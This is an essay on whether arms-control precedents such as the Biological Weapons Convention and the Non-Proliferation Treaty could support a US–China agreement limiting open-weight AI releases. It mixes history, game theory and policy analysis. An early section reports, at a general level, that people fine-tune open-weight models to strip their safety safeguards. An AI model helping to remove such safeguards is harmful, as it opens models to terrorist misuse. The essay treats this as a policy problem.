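# Nonproliferation regimes as precedents for a US–China arrangement on open-weight AI releases

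## What would it mean for rivals to restrict open-weight releases together?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are now among the leading publishers of these models, and OpenAI, Google and Meta have published some too. Researchers and officials in China and the United States worry that a terrorist group could use a sufficiently capable model to make a pathogen or attack a power company. One proposed response is for the two countries, which compete over almost every part of AI, to agree on a class of models that nobody under their control may publish. The proposal draws on precedents from between 1972 and 2004, when rival powers several times agreed to restrict weapons technology while continuing to compete with each other.

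### Weights, and why publication is final

A language model produces text by putting its input through a long series of calculations. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an update to a review by experts from some thirty countries, defines a model's weights as the parameters that determine how it generates outputs. These are the numbers in the calculations, and training adjusts them until the output is good. Training is the expensive part, so anyone who obtains the finished weights gets the result without paying for it.

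"Open-weight" is narrower than "open-source". Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel note in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that many "open" AI releases leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch. They can still run and change it, which is what matters for misuse.

Companies offer most of the strongest models only as online services. Users send requests to the company's computers and receive answers, while the weights stay on those computers. The company can therefore screen requests, keep records, require proof of identity from a virologist who wants fuller answers, and close the account of anyone who abuses the service. If someone finds a way around the model safeguards (the measures that make a model refuse dangerous requests, or leave it unable to help with them), the company can fix the fault for every user at once. *International AI Safety Report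 2026* (2026) observes that the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a corrected version and hope that people install it.

Users can also remove a model's safeguards after downloading its weights. They can fine-tune the model, or train it a little further on new examples, so that it stops refusing requests. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Developers have tried to build models that resist this, but according to *International AI Safety Report 2025*, fewer than 100 examples can be enough to reverse such techniques. Leaving hazardous material out of the training data looks sturdier. Still, *Open Technical Problems* concludes that enough fine-tuning will undo any model's safeguards, so developers can at best make removing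 them onerous.

Released models cannot be recalled either. A hosting site can delete its own copy, but not the copies that people have stored or posted elsewhere. Legal terms do little to help. Meta's licence forbade military use of its models, but Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that they were used for Chinese military purposes anyway. National borders are not much more effective. Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper report in The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) that China bans Hugging Face, the largest Western site for distributing open models, but 41 percent of the models downloaded from it come from Chinese companies.

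The decision therefore has to be made before release. A restriction would most naturally be a release threshold, a measured level of dangerous capability above which developers would not release the weights. If the threshold were set too high, or a model's capability were underestimated, the resulting release could not be undone.

### Denial, mutual limits and nonproliferation

Governments restrict technology for different reasons, and in the debate about AI these run together.

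One reason to restrict a technology is to deny it to a rival, as Washington did with its October 2022 controls on exports of advanced AI chips. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) describes those controls as explicitly designed to protect an American advantage by restricting Chinese access. Washington partly loosened them in January 2026, when it moved some chips from a presumption of refusal to case-by-case review. A rival cannot be expected to agree to restrictions meant to deny it the technology.

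Under mutual limits, by contrast, both rivals accept a ceiling on what they themselves hold or do. The United States and the Soviet Union did this in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted defences against each other's missiles. The AI equivalent would be an agreement to stop or cap development, such as the one drafted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), an American paper discussed below, calls such agreements implausible because armed forces want the capabilities that a pause would forbid.

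Nonproliferation aims to keep a technology from those who do not yet have it, whether states outside the agreement or non-state actors such as terrorist organisations, without limiting what the parties themselves hold. A US–China restriction on open-weight releases would fit this description. Both countries could still build the most capable models they can, use them and sell access to them; they would only agree to stop the publication of some. Zheng Lefeng, a Chinese participant in an unofficial dialogue between the two countries, makes the same distinction in Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a set of essays from January 2026. Zheng writes that the objective is "not to constrain each other's AI development" but to restrict what non-state actors can get.

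In practice, the line between nonproliferation and denying technology to a rival blurs easily. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) calls the American chip controls the beginnings of a de facto non-proliferation regime, but also says their main aim is to limit China. *Superintelligence Strategy* presents chip controls as a way to keep chips from rogue actors, but illustrates smuggling with a shipment diverted through Singapore to China. Tsinghua CISS, a security institute in Beijing, complains that Washington wants to talk about shared risks from advanced AI while treating China's own progress as a strategic threat. A nonproliferation offer that looks like an attempt to hold China back will probably fail, whatever its merits.

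The suspicion has some basis, because anyone can use published weights, including the rival's laboratories. An American promise to withhold certain models would incidentally keep them from Chinese firms, and a Chinese promise would take free models away from the many American companies that now build on them. A release agreement meant to prevent proliferation can therefore still shift the competition in one side's favour.

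### The four precedents

Most of the historical evidence comes from four arrangements. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) is a treaty with 189 parties, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Universalization Toolkit for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2026). China joined in 1984, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026). The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) and the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) are supplier groups, whose members are able to export a sensitive technology and follow common rules for doing so. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) orders every government to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state actors. Chatham House's *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) confirms that the resolution is legally binding on all UN members.

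| Regime | Year | Legal form | Members | What it restricts | Who is denied it | Is compliance checked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BWC | Opened 1972, in force 1975 | Treaty | 189 states, with the US, Russia and China | Germs and toxins without a peaceful justification; weapons and equipment to deliver them | Everyone, the parties included | No inspections; annual reports, consultation, complaints to the Security Council |
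| NSG | 1975; guidelines published 1978 | Voluntary guidelines | 48 governments, with the US, Russia and (since 2004) China | Nuclear material, reactors and related plant; dual-use items | Buyers who might make nuclear explosives; for the core list, non-nuclear-weapon states without full-scope IAEA safeguards | IAEA safeguards apply in the buyer's country; each supplier decides its own licences |
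| MTCR | 1987 | Informal political understanding | 35 states, with the US and (since 1995) Russia; not China | Above all rockets and drones able to carry 500 kg for 300 km, and their parts | Any buyer, with a strong presumption of refusal for the largest systems | No; partners consult each other |
| Resolution 1540 | 2004 | Binding Security Council resolution | All UN member states | Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, delivery systems, related materials | Non-state actors | States report to a committee; no inspections |

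(IAEA safeguards are the inspections and accounting by which the International Atomic Energy Agency detects diversion of nuclear material.)

These arrangements match the AI proposal less closely than their advocates tend to imply. The BWC is largely a mutual limit, since its parties gave up the weapons, though it also forbids passing them on. The two supplier groups were formed out of concern about states. The NSG's founders met after India, which was not a recognised nuclear-weapon state, exploded a device in 1974 using technology that other countries had supplied for peaceful purposes. Of the four, only Resolution 1540 is aimed mainly at terrorists, and the Security Council imposed it on all other states, whereas the AI proposal would be a bargain between two rivals.

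These regimes do little verification. Only the nuclear regime has inspectors, and they visit the customer rather than the supplier. Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) have never agreed on a way to verify it, and CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) records that a working group on strengthening the convention was still meeting in Geneva in August 2026. Rivals have therefore signed an agreement without watertight verification, which is mildly encouraging for anyone who thinks a US–China agreement must wait for it. However, compliance with the BWC has been poor.

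### The claim

The argument from precedent is roughly that the United States and the Soviet Union, though enemies, cooperated to keep nuclear material and weaponised germs from third countries and terrorists because neither gained from their spread. The United States and China are rivals today, but neither gains if terrorists get weights that help them make a weapon, and an epidemic started with the help of either country's model could kill people in both. On this argument, the two should be able to agree to restrict open-weight releases.

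*Superintelligence Strategy* makes this case, arguing that Washington worked with Moscow and Beijing on nuclear, biological and chemical arms "not from altruism but from self-preservation". It considers the public release of weapons-capable weights potentially a far greater threat than their theft by a rival superpower, because terrorists are much likelier than governments to use a bioweapon. It suggests an international ban on releasing the weights of models that match an expert virologist.

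The paper describes the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 as an agreement to keep fissile material out of terrorists' hands, but *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) makes clear that the treaty's main purpose was to stop more states from arming. Zheng argues more accurately that decades of controls on states also, indirectly, made nuclear weapons very hard for non-state actors to obtain. The paper also cites the Nunn–Lugar programme, under which Americans helped secure weapons material in Russia. That programme began after the Soviet Union had collapsed, so it is weak evidence of what two confident competitors will do.

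Writers on both sides treat terrorist misuse of AI as a shared concern. Kyle Chan, an American contributor to the Brookings essays, wants common rules for model behaviour so that terrorists cannot pick the laxer country's system. Qi Haotian, writing from the Chinese side, replies that preventing such misuse is no concession to a rival. Lu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* ("Misuse of AI by non-state actors and its impact on international security"), a Tsinghua collection, treat terrorist use of advanced models as a serious risk to international peace. Around their leaders' summit in May 2026, the two governments announced that they would work together to keep non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models, according to TechCentral's *US, China to coordinate on AI threats* (2026).

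### What would have to be true

For the claim to hold, the danger has to be real, both governments have to see it, it has to outweigh what each would gain by releasing, and the two of them have to be able to control it. A little notation shows how these fit together. Let Δp be the amount by which an agreement lowers the chance of a catastrophic attack on a country, H the harm that such an attack would do there, and G what the country gives up by not publishing. A government gains from the agreement if

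Δp × H > G

and both governments have to reach that answer, each by its own estimates.

Published weights are dangerous only if they give uplift, meaning that they make a person more able to cause harm than the other available means would. A model that only repeats a textbook gives no uplift. Özcan and colleagues concede that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but they warn that this doesn't prove the models are safe. Qi adds that uplift is one of several factors. AI-assisted design of organisms is most dangerous where laboratories are badly supervised and materials cross borders freely, so better supervision might lower the risk without any limit on releases.

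Even if the uplift is real, the two governments may assess it differently. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports Boudreaux's argument that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and had found a common interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. Boudreaux thinks a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share a view of what stability in AI would mean. The Tsinghua and Brookings essays show that specialists in the two countries already describe the terrorist threat in similar terms, but these scholars do not decide what Chinese or American companies may publish.

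AI differs most from the precedents in G. A government that declines to export a missile loses a sale, but one that stops its companies from publishing strong models loses influence over what the rest of the world builds on, which the US and China both want. The American AI Action Plan backs open models, and China's 2025 Global AI Governance Action Plan calls for open-source communities across borders, as *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) sets out. Loke and Casper add that open models help China to blunt American chip controls. They nonetheless see a common interest in restraint, because a disaster traced to an open model would turn the public in both countries against all open models. This would make a narrow threshold, covering only the most dangerous models, much easier to accept than a broad one.

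Δp in the inequality also depends on how much of the supply the two countries control. If a third country publishes an equivalent model a month later, the agreement has only delayed access by a month. Chan argues for a bilateral deal because American and Chinese laboratories build the vast majority of the top models. Acting alone looks inadequate for Washington because, as Hall points out in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, the spread of Chinese open-weight models exposes the limits of safeguards that a developer controls. But Zheng calls cooperation between the two countries necessary but "far from sufficient", because AI is cheap to copy and commercial everywhere. Mistral, a French company, already publishes its own open-weight models. Other governments could also steal models. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), company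 security is unlikely to stop a well-resourced state. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would not bind a third government that stole a model.

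## Why would rivals cooperate to keep weapons from others?

Whether a government gains by withholding a technology depends partly on what its rival does. If the rival supplies it anyway, the government loses a sale or a grateful ally, and the technology still spreads. Scholars of nuclear weapons have tried to explain how two hostile governments overcome this problem, mainly by studying the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which the United States and the Soviet Union drafted largely between themselves during the Cold War.

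### Two suppliers and one buyer

Suppose two rival states, A and B, can each sell a third state the plant it needs to make a bomb. The sale is worth 3 to a lone seller, or 1.5 to each if both sell. Once the buyer has the bomb, A and B suffer the same harm, whoever made the sale.

| Harm to each supplier | Neither sells | Only A sells | Both sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A 0, B 0 | A +1, B −2 | A −0.5, B −0.5 |
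| 4 | A 0, B 0 | A −1, B −4 | A −2.5, B −2.5 |

With a harm of 2, A does better by selling, whatever B does. If B refrains, A gets +1 instead of 0, and if B sells, A gets −0.5 instead of −2. B reasons the same way, so both sell and get −0.5 each, although they could have had 0 each by refraining. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Neither side would keep a bare promise to refrain, because each would gain by breaking it.

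With a harm of 4, A no longer wants to sell if B refrains, since 0 is better than −1. But if B is going to sell, A should sell too, because −2.5 is better than −4. A's choice therefore depends on how much it trusts B to refrain. If p is the chance that B refrains, A can expect −p − 2.5(1 − p) from selling and −4(1 − p) from refraining, so refraining is better only if p is above 0.6. At a harm of 10, a chance of about 18 percent would be enough. The more harm both governments expect, the less trust they need to cooperate.

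If no other state will sell, a supplier does better to refrain once the harm from the buyer getting the bomb exceeds the full value of the sale. But if its rival or a third state is certain to sell, the supplier gains nothing by refraining, however large the harm, because the buyer gets the bomb either way.

Repeated dealings can help rivals cooperate even in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose new buyers keep appearing, and each supplier responds to a single sale by the other by selling freely from then on. A supplier that cheats gains 1 in that round and loses 0.5 in every later one. Restraint is the better choice if each side values the next round at least two-thirds as much as the present one, and if each can tell when the other has sold.

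*Working with the Adversary* (McDonnell, 2023), a study for the American research organisation CNA, draws similar conditions from three American attempts to cooperate with Moscow on nuclear risks. In July 1955 President Eisenhower proposed that each country let the other fly over its territory, and the Soviet government refused within two weeks. A moratorium on nuclear tests began in 1958 and collapsed in 1961. The third attempt, a bargain about nuclear weapons in NATO, succeeded and opened the way to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. McDonnell concludes that such cooperation tends to last when neither side expects to gain on the other, when leaders take a long view, and when cheating is hard to hide. These cases fit the arithmetic above, though three are too few to prove a rule.

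The equal harm in this example is unrealistic, because a state that arms its own ally may expect most of the harm to fall on its rival. *Exporting the Bomb* (Kroenig 2009) starts from this unevenness and explains sensitive nuclear exports by the supplier's strategic position. The superpowers had to solve the same problem of uneven harm in the 1960s, when their own allies were the most likely recipients of nuclear weapons.

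### The collusion theory

*Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman 2015) argues that the superpowers had to work together to coerce some states into complying with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but that this was practical only because most states complied without coercion. On this view, neither of the two earlier standard accounts of the treaty is enough alone. In one, the nuclear powers formed a cartel and imposed the treaty on everyone else. In the other, the treaty was a grand bargain in which most states willingly agreed to forgo nuclear weapons in return for help with civilian nuclear power and a promise of eventual disarmament.

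The scholars' reviews in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017) explain why Washington and Moscow cooperated. Most governments preferred a world with few nuclear powers to one with many. A few wanted the bomb anyway, and if they had got it, the others might have changed their minds. The two superpowers took on the burden of stopping those few. Coe and Vaynman call this "collusion" because the two powers reached their understanding in private, sometimes disguised it, and acted at the expense of particular states. They support their theory with a formal model, archival documents and a data set of how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply with the Nonproliferation Treaty.

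Both superpowers could have pushed for a nonproliferation treaty in the 1950s, but each still saw advantages in letting chosen allies have nuclear weapons. In a roundtable on Nicholas Miller's book *Stopping the Bomb* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues 2019), Coe explains why this lost its appeal. If Washington let its allies arm, Moscow would let its own allies arm in response. Neither side would end up far ahead, and both would lose influence over allies who no longer needed their protection. President Kennedy, for example, worried that Israel's reactor might lead Egypt to ask the Soviet Union for help with nuclear weapons.

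*Strategies of Inhibition* (Gavin 2015) offers a related theory in which Moscow matters less. It argues that the United States has tried since 1945 to slow, halt and reverse the spread of nuclear weapons, among friends as well as enemies, to protect itself from nuclear attack and keep its freedom of action. Washington's tools included treaties, alliances, security guarantees, sanctions and preventive military action. On this view, American cooperation with a rival needs no special explanation, because Washington would use whatever worked.

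The historian Leopoldo Nuti, a contributor to Maddux and Macdonald's forum, thinks that Gavin makes the policy look more consistent than it was. In the late 1950s, the Eisenhower administration shared some of its nuclear weapons with NATO allies instead of working with Moscow to stop the spread. A congressional committee that inspected American bases in Europe in 1960 found that control over some of the weapons had become dangerously weak. Any account of the treaty has to explain why Washington gave up that approach.

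### How Washington and Moscow reached a common text

Both superpowers had considered helping their allies get nuclear weapons. *Negotiations on Articles I & II of NPT* (Selezneva, 2025) recounts that the Soviet Union promised China assistance, then quarrelled with it and stopped before handing over anything substantial. The American plans lasted longer. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, many Europeans doubted that the United States would still defend them if its own cities were open to attack. Some governments began to consider acquiring their own nuclear weapons, and Washington worried most about West Germany.

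In December 1960 the American secretary of state, Christian Herter, offered NATO a shared fleet, the Multilateral Force. It was to begin with five submarines carrying Polaris nuclear missiles, and coded switches would leave the American president in sole control of firing them. Its American supporters saw it as a nonproliferation measure because it was meant to give the allies enough of a part in nuclear defence that they wouldn't want their own bombs.

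Soviet leaders, barely fifteen years after the war, believed instead that a shared fleet would bring West Germany closer to nuclear weapons. By 1964 the plan involved crews of mixed nationality, so West German servicemen would work beside the missiles, and Soviet negotiators argued that this amounted to access. They wanted a treaty that kept non-nuclear states away from the weapons in any form. Moscow gave up little by asking for this, since it had never let its own allies near its warheads. Washington had to bargain with its allies and with Moscow at the same time. Selezneva attributes much of the almost three-year deadlock to disagreement over transfer and control.

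The American and Soviet draft treaties of 1965 differed over whether allies could share nuclear weapons. The American draft would have stopped any increase in the number of states or organisations with independent power to use them. It would have allowed a NATO nuclear fleet as long as the United States kept its veto. The Soviet draft would have barred non-nuclear states from any share in the ownership, control or use of the weapons, even through an alliance.

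Meanwhile, Western support for the fleet was weakening, and few allies besides West Germany were keen on it. The American Department of Defense thought the extra missiles were redundant and preferred to consult allies about nuclear planning. NATO took this approach by setting up a Nuclear Planning Group, which gave the allies a voice in policy without a fleet of their own, and Washington let the Multilateral Force proposal lapse. McDonnell dates the resulting US–Soviet understanding to between 1964 and 1966, and calls it a critical but often overlooked step towards the treaty.

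The agreed wording bars nuclear-weapon states from transferring nuclear weapons, or control over them, "to any recipient whatsoever", including an alliance, and bars non-nuclear states from receiving them. It does not mention American bombs that stay in American custody on allied soil. The United States took this to mean that its existing arrangements could continue. The Soviet Union, which had its own nuclear forces stationed in allied countries, muted its objections.

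In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted separate but identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to the disarmament conference in Geneva. They left the article on inspections blank because they had not yet agreed on it. They settled that article in January 1968 and presented a joint draft in March, and the treaty opened for signature on 1 July. *The Nuclear Club*, a history, explains that the treaty limited the recognised nuclear powers to five by counting only states that had tested before 1 January 1967. Two of those five, France and China, did not join until 1992.

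The United States and the Soviet Union were able to agree on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because they left vague whether it allowed NATO's nuclear arrangements. Since 2014 Russia has claimed that these arrangements violate the treaty, but the dispute had stayed in the background for several decades before that.

### Why they changed their minds

Scholars disagree about why Washington turned to a nonproliferation treaty. Coe and Vaynman stress the trouble that newly nuclear allies caused both superpowers. France, which tested in 1960, caused trouble for the United States, and China did so for the Soviet Union. Miller replies in Saunders and colleagues that China's first test, in October 1964, was decisive. In 1963 American intelligence had judged that a Chinese test probably would not lead India to start a weapons programme. Shortly after the test, it rated the chances that India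 would start one "better than even". A committee under Roswell Gilpatric then warned President Johnson that more countries might follow, and Washington dropped the Multilateral Force in favour of a treaty.

Coe answers that the change began earlier. From 1961 the Kennedy administration discouraged allies from arming, tried to talk France out of its weapons and added an American veto to the proposed fleet. Miller attributes these steps to Kennedy's own convictions and concern about West Germany and China, and notes that the fleet plan, the main obstacle to a treaty, survived them. Miller seems to be right about the timing, since Coe and Vaynman themselves accept that the discussions after China's test led Washington to abandon the fleet. But Miller's explanation is incomplete without Coe's, because the Gilpatric committee recognised that the United States couldn't stop the spread of nuclear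 weapons without Soviet help, and Moscow would hardly have enforced a rule that exempted America's friends.

Nuti gives a third explanation, which like Boudreaux's starts from the superpowers' vulnerability to each other. After crises over Berlin and Cuba showed how easily a war might start, both wanted to stabilise Europe, and keeping the bomb from West Germany was central to that. Nonproliferation resulted partly from this rapprochement. Nuti quotes research by Balazs Szalontai in which a Soviet diplomat at the United Nations says that the treaty "is directed against the FRG" (West Germany). The diplomat thought an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension.

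The two governments therefore had somewhat different fears. Washington worried about a long chain of new nuclear states after China, while Moscow worried mainly about West Germany. One treaty served both purposes because a rule that applied to everyone also applied to West Germany. This looser kind of common interest is probably easier to find than a shared fear, but it also left each government free to care less about the cases that worried only the other.

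### The warning about South Africa

The clearest case of the two powers acting together after the treaty came in August 1977. The National Security Archive's *The Discovery of South Africa's Secret Nuclear Test Site, August 1977* (2023) describes how Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, wrote to President Carter that the Soviet Union had detected a nuclear test site in South Africa. He asked for "energetic efforts" to stop a new nuclear state from emerging. He also wrote to the British prime minister, James Callaghan, on 8 August. The site was at Vastrap in the Kalahari Desert, where workers had drilled two shafts 750 feet deep, according to The Telegraph's *Britain learned of South African nuclear programme from USSR*.

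Moscow took some risk in sharing this warning. A Soviet satellite had passed over the site on 3 and 4 July, but NTI, an American organisation that works on weapons of mass destruction, thinks the warning probably also endangered a Soviet spy in South Africa. The Americans did not simply take Moscow's word. Christopher (1977) asked for the site's coordinates, size and layout in *Response to Soviet Message on South Africa*, a draft reply of 10 August. In another document from the National Security Archive, Washington agreed that the two powers shared "a special responsibility" for preventing new nuclear states from emerging, but said it had no evidence of a coming test.

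Within days, American intelligence confirmed that the place looked like an underground test site. The U.S. Department of State (1977) then wrote to the French government that the United States and France, as South Africa's most important nuclear suppliers, had an "urgent and grave responsibility" to prevent an explosion. Britain prepared a parallel protest. *Pages 28-31 from FCO 452131*, a British Foreign Office file, describes a stormy meeting at which South African officials denied everything. It also shows that the British considered Soviet motives, because the accusation came just before an international conference in Lagos. At the end of August, South Africa told its embassies that it would carry out no nuclear explosive tests "of any kind", according to the Wilson Center's *Cable from South African Embassy in the US* (1977).

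The pressure on South Africa was joint only in a loose sense. Moscow supplied information but had no leverage in Pretoria, while Western governments had trade and diplomatic access. They could act on Brezhnev's warning without trusting him because American satellites could check it, and a true warning was useful whatever his motives. South Africa carried out no test at the site that year, but it went on to build six nuclear weapons, which it later dismantled. So the pressure probably prevented an open test, which would have alarmed other countries, but it did not stop the programme.

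Moscow also gave up little by stopping South Africa, since it had no ties there to lose. The record is poorer where one of the powers needed the country concerned. The Soviet Union refrained from criticising India's nuclear test in 1974, when West Germany had already signed the treaty and a nuclear India might help to balance China. The United States relaxed its pressure on Pakistan after Soviet troops entered neighbouring Afghanistan in 1979. Harold Brown, Carter's secretary of defence, said that Washington still objected to Pakistan's programme but would "set that aside for the time being". In Nuti's view, both superpowers opposed the spread of nuclear weapons most firmly when nothing more urgent was at stake.

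### When suppliers compete

The cases so far concern two governments that could more or less control who got the technology. *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe 2019) looks at what happens when they can't. It divides the nuclear trade into buyers, suppliers and "thwarters", the great powers that try to regulate it. Suppliers want market share. When there are many of them, a buyer can play them off against each other for lower prices, better equipment and looser conditions, and a supplier known for strict rules loses contracts to more lenient ones.

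Suppliers can limit the spread of nuclear weapons by forming a cartel. Its members agree not to sell the most dangerous facilities, especially those for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium, and to attach the same conditions to everything else they sell. Only great powers can organise such a cartel, which is easiest when there is only one great power and hardest when there are several in intense rivalry.

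To test this, Gheorghe traced the suppliers of 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment and reprocessing plants. Between 1945 and 1974, which Gheorghe treats as a period of intense US–Soviet rivalry and an open market for nuclear technology, seven states acquired nuclear weapons, or about one every four years. From 1975 to 1990, when the rivalry was milder and exporters had agreed on common rules, only two more states acquired them. From 1991 to 2014, when the United States was the only superpower, North Korea acquired nuclear weapons and South Africa gave them up.

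The pattern fits, but it rests on ten countries. Two of the first seven were the United States and the Soviet Union, which no supplier cartel could have stopped. Other things also changed in the 1970s, and Miller argues in Saunders and colleagues that American sanctions mattered more than export rules. No country firmly aligned with the United States has started a weapons programme since the late 1970s, while several others have, and export rules that bound all the main exporters would not explain the difference. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also falls within Gheorghe's period of intense rivalry, so the two powers could evidently agree on what not to give their allies years before they could organise the exporters.

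These findings are compatible if agreeing on a rule and controlling the supply are separate problems. Coe and Vaynman show that enemies can agree on a rule. Gheorghe's evidence suggests that hostility makes controlling the supply much harder, and that every additional supplier makes it harder still. Gheorghe expects several competing great powers to regulate the trade worst of all. The Quincy Institute's January 2026 brief *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* likewise warns that growing rivalry is eroding the cooperation that nuclear nonproliferation depended on. A US–China agreement on AI would have to begin under the conditions that Gheorghe considers least favourable, and with more than two possible suppliers.

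### CoCom and the difference the target makes

The Cold War also produced a supplier group with a different purpose, to keep strategic goods from the Soviet Union and its allies. The United States and its West European allies set up this group, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), in 1949, and China soon became a target too. Members kept common lists of arms, nuclear items and civilian goods with military uses. They needed one another's consent to make exceptions for the more sensitive items, so any one government could block a sale.

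CoCom's members faced the same temptation as the two suppliers in the example. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviet Union advanced milling equipment that could help it make quieter submarine propellers. But the buyer in this case was the rival itself, so CoCom had to rely on an alliance and on American pressure within it. Its members disbanded it in 1994, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. CoCom is therefore a precedent for American controls on advanced chips, but a poor one for an agreement with China.

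Yet Washington maintained this embargo against Moscow throughout the negotiations on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and still had it in place when Brezhnev's letter arrived. The embargo did not prevent the two rivals from cooperating against the spread of nuclear weapons, partly because the two policies hardly overlapped. The treaty did not require either superpower to give the other anything on CoCom's lists, or to go without anything the other had been supplying.

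## How did the Biological Weapons Convention win agreement without inspections?

The Non-Proliferation Treaty let the United States and the Soviet Union keep their nuclear weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, which they signed four years later, required every party to give up biological weapons completely but provided no inspectors to check compliance. The United States had already ended its programme by then, while the Soviet Union was secretly enlarging its own.

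### From a British draft to a joint one

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas and germs in war, but governments could still make and store both. After 1945 diplomats tried without success to ban the weapons themselves as part of general disarmament. The Trench (2018), a website on chemical and biological disarmament, describes a British working paper of 1968 that proposed a narrower, separate treaty on biological warfare. Britain presented a full draft the next year.

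The Soviet Union and many non-aligned governments wanted a single treaty for chemical and biological weapons. Chemical weapons were harder to ban because armies had used them on a large scale in the First World War and still held large stocks. A chemical treaty was not ready to sign until 1993, so a combined treaty would probably have delayed the ban on biological weapons by two decades.

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and confine its research to defence. He also backed the British draft. Three months later he extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living things produce. Jonathan Tucker's *A Farewell to Germs* (2002) describes the review that led to the decision. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep some ability to retaliate in kind, but other advisers persuaded Nixon that nuclear weapons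 already deterred a biological attack.

Moscow changed its position on 30 March 1971, when the Soviet Union and its allies submitted a draft that dealt with biological weapons alone. *Germ warfare pact nearer* (1971), a report in the New Zealand newspaper Press, called this a sudden end to two years of criticism of the British text. Guhin's White House staff note of the same day, *Shift in Soviet CBW Arms Control Position at Geneva*, suggested that Moscow expected the United States to ratify the Geneva Protocol soon. The Soviet ambassador had earlier hinted at trading a change in position for ratification. CBW Events quotes press reports that explain the change more simply by pointing to a Communist Party congress that opened in Moscow that day, with disarmament among its subjects.

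The United States decided to negotiate from the Soviet draft because it contained most of the British ideas. In *Negotiation of a Convention Banning Biological Weapons*, a memorandum to Nixon from the spring of 1971, Kissinger listed the remaining disagreements. Some Soviet clauses implied that the Geneva Protocol already banned tear gas and herbicides, which American forces were using in Vietnam, and the United States planned to reject those clauses firmly. The Soviet draft also had no article banning the use of biological weapons. The Americans thought they could do without one, since a country that may not possess a weapon cannot lawfully use it, and asked only for a line in the preamble.

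On 5 August 1971 the two sides submitted separate but identical drafts, as they had with the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1967. The UN General Assembly approved the text in December by 110 votes to none, with one abstention. The convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and came into force on 26 March 1975.

### Why agreement was cheap

The United States gave up almost nothing by agreeing (G in the earlier inequality was close to zero), because Nixon had already renounced biological weapons. Kissinger told him that a treaty would bind other countries to a policy the United States had adopted on its own.

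Tucker notes in *Biological warfare*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that secret field trials had shown American officials that biological weapons could kill on a mass scale. He finds it plausible that defence planners feared a "poor man's atomic bomb", a cheap weapon with which hostile countries in the Third World could offset the American nuclear arsenal. On this reading, Nixon renounced biological weapons partly to mislead those countries into thinking that germs had little military use. A nuclear power could gain from a ban that also bound it, because it had another way to deter attack and the countries that worried it did not.

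The lack of inspections also made the treaty easier to accept. According to a memorandum by Kissinger, neither the British nor the Soviet draft provided for on-site verification, but Milton Leitenberg, a historian of the Soviet programme, writes for CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, that the British draft had such a provision and the joint text dropped it. American agencies thought inspections could work only if they were extraordinarily intrusive, for the United States as well as the Soviet Union, so they judged a complaints procedure to be "the only attainable system and hence adequate for these particular weapons". That reasoning is acceptable only if being cheated would do little harm, and Washington thought this was the case because it had nuclear weapons to fall back on.

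Soviet motives are harder to establish. The expected American ratification, the party congress and the convention's promise of further talks on chemical weapons may all have mattered. But a treaty without inspections also constrained the Soviet government very little if it did not intend to comply.

### What the parties promised

In Article I, parties promise "never in any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological weapons, which rules out keeping some for retaliation. The article bans any germ or toxin of a type or in a quantity that has no peaceful justification, along with weapons and equipment for delivering them, but it doesn't list specific germs. The same anthrax culture can therefore be lawful in a vaccine factory and unlawful in a weapons plant. An inspector would have to judge what people meant to do with it, often from equipment with many ordinary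 uses. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, recalls that restrictions on breweries were even considered in early efforts at control.

The nonproliferation duty is in Article III. In the text reprinted in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes*, parties promise not to transfer the weapons "to any recipient whatsoever". This phrase, which also appears in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, plainly includes terrorists. But the article's ban on helping others make the weapons covers only "any State, group of States or international organizations", which leaves terrorists out. On a literal reading, a government that gave a terrorist group advice, without any germs or equipment, might not break Article III.

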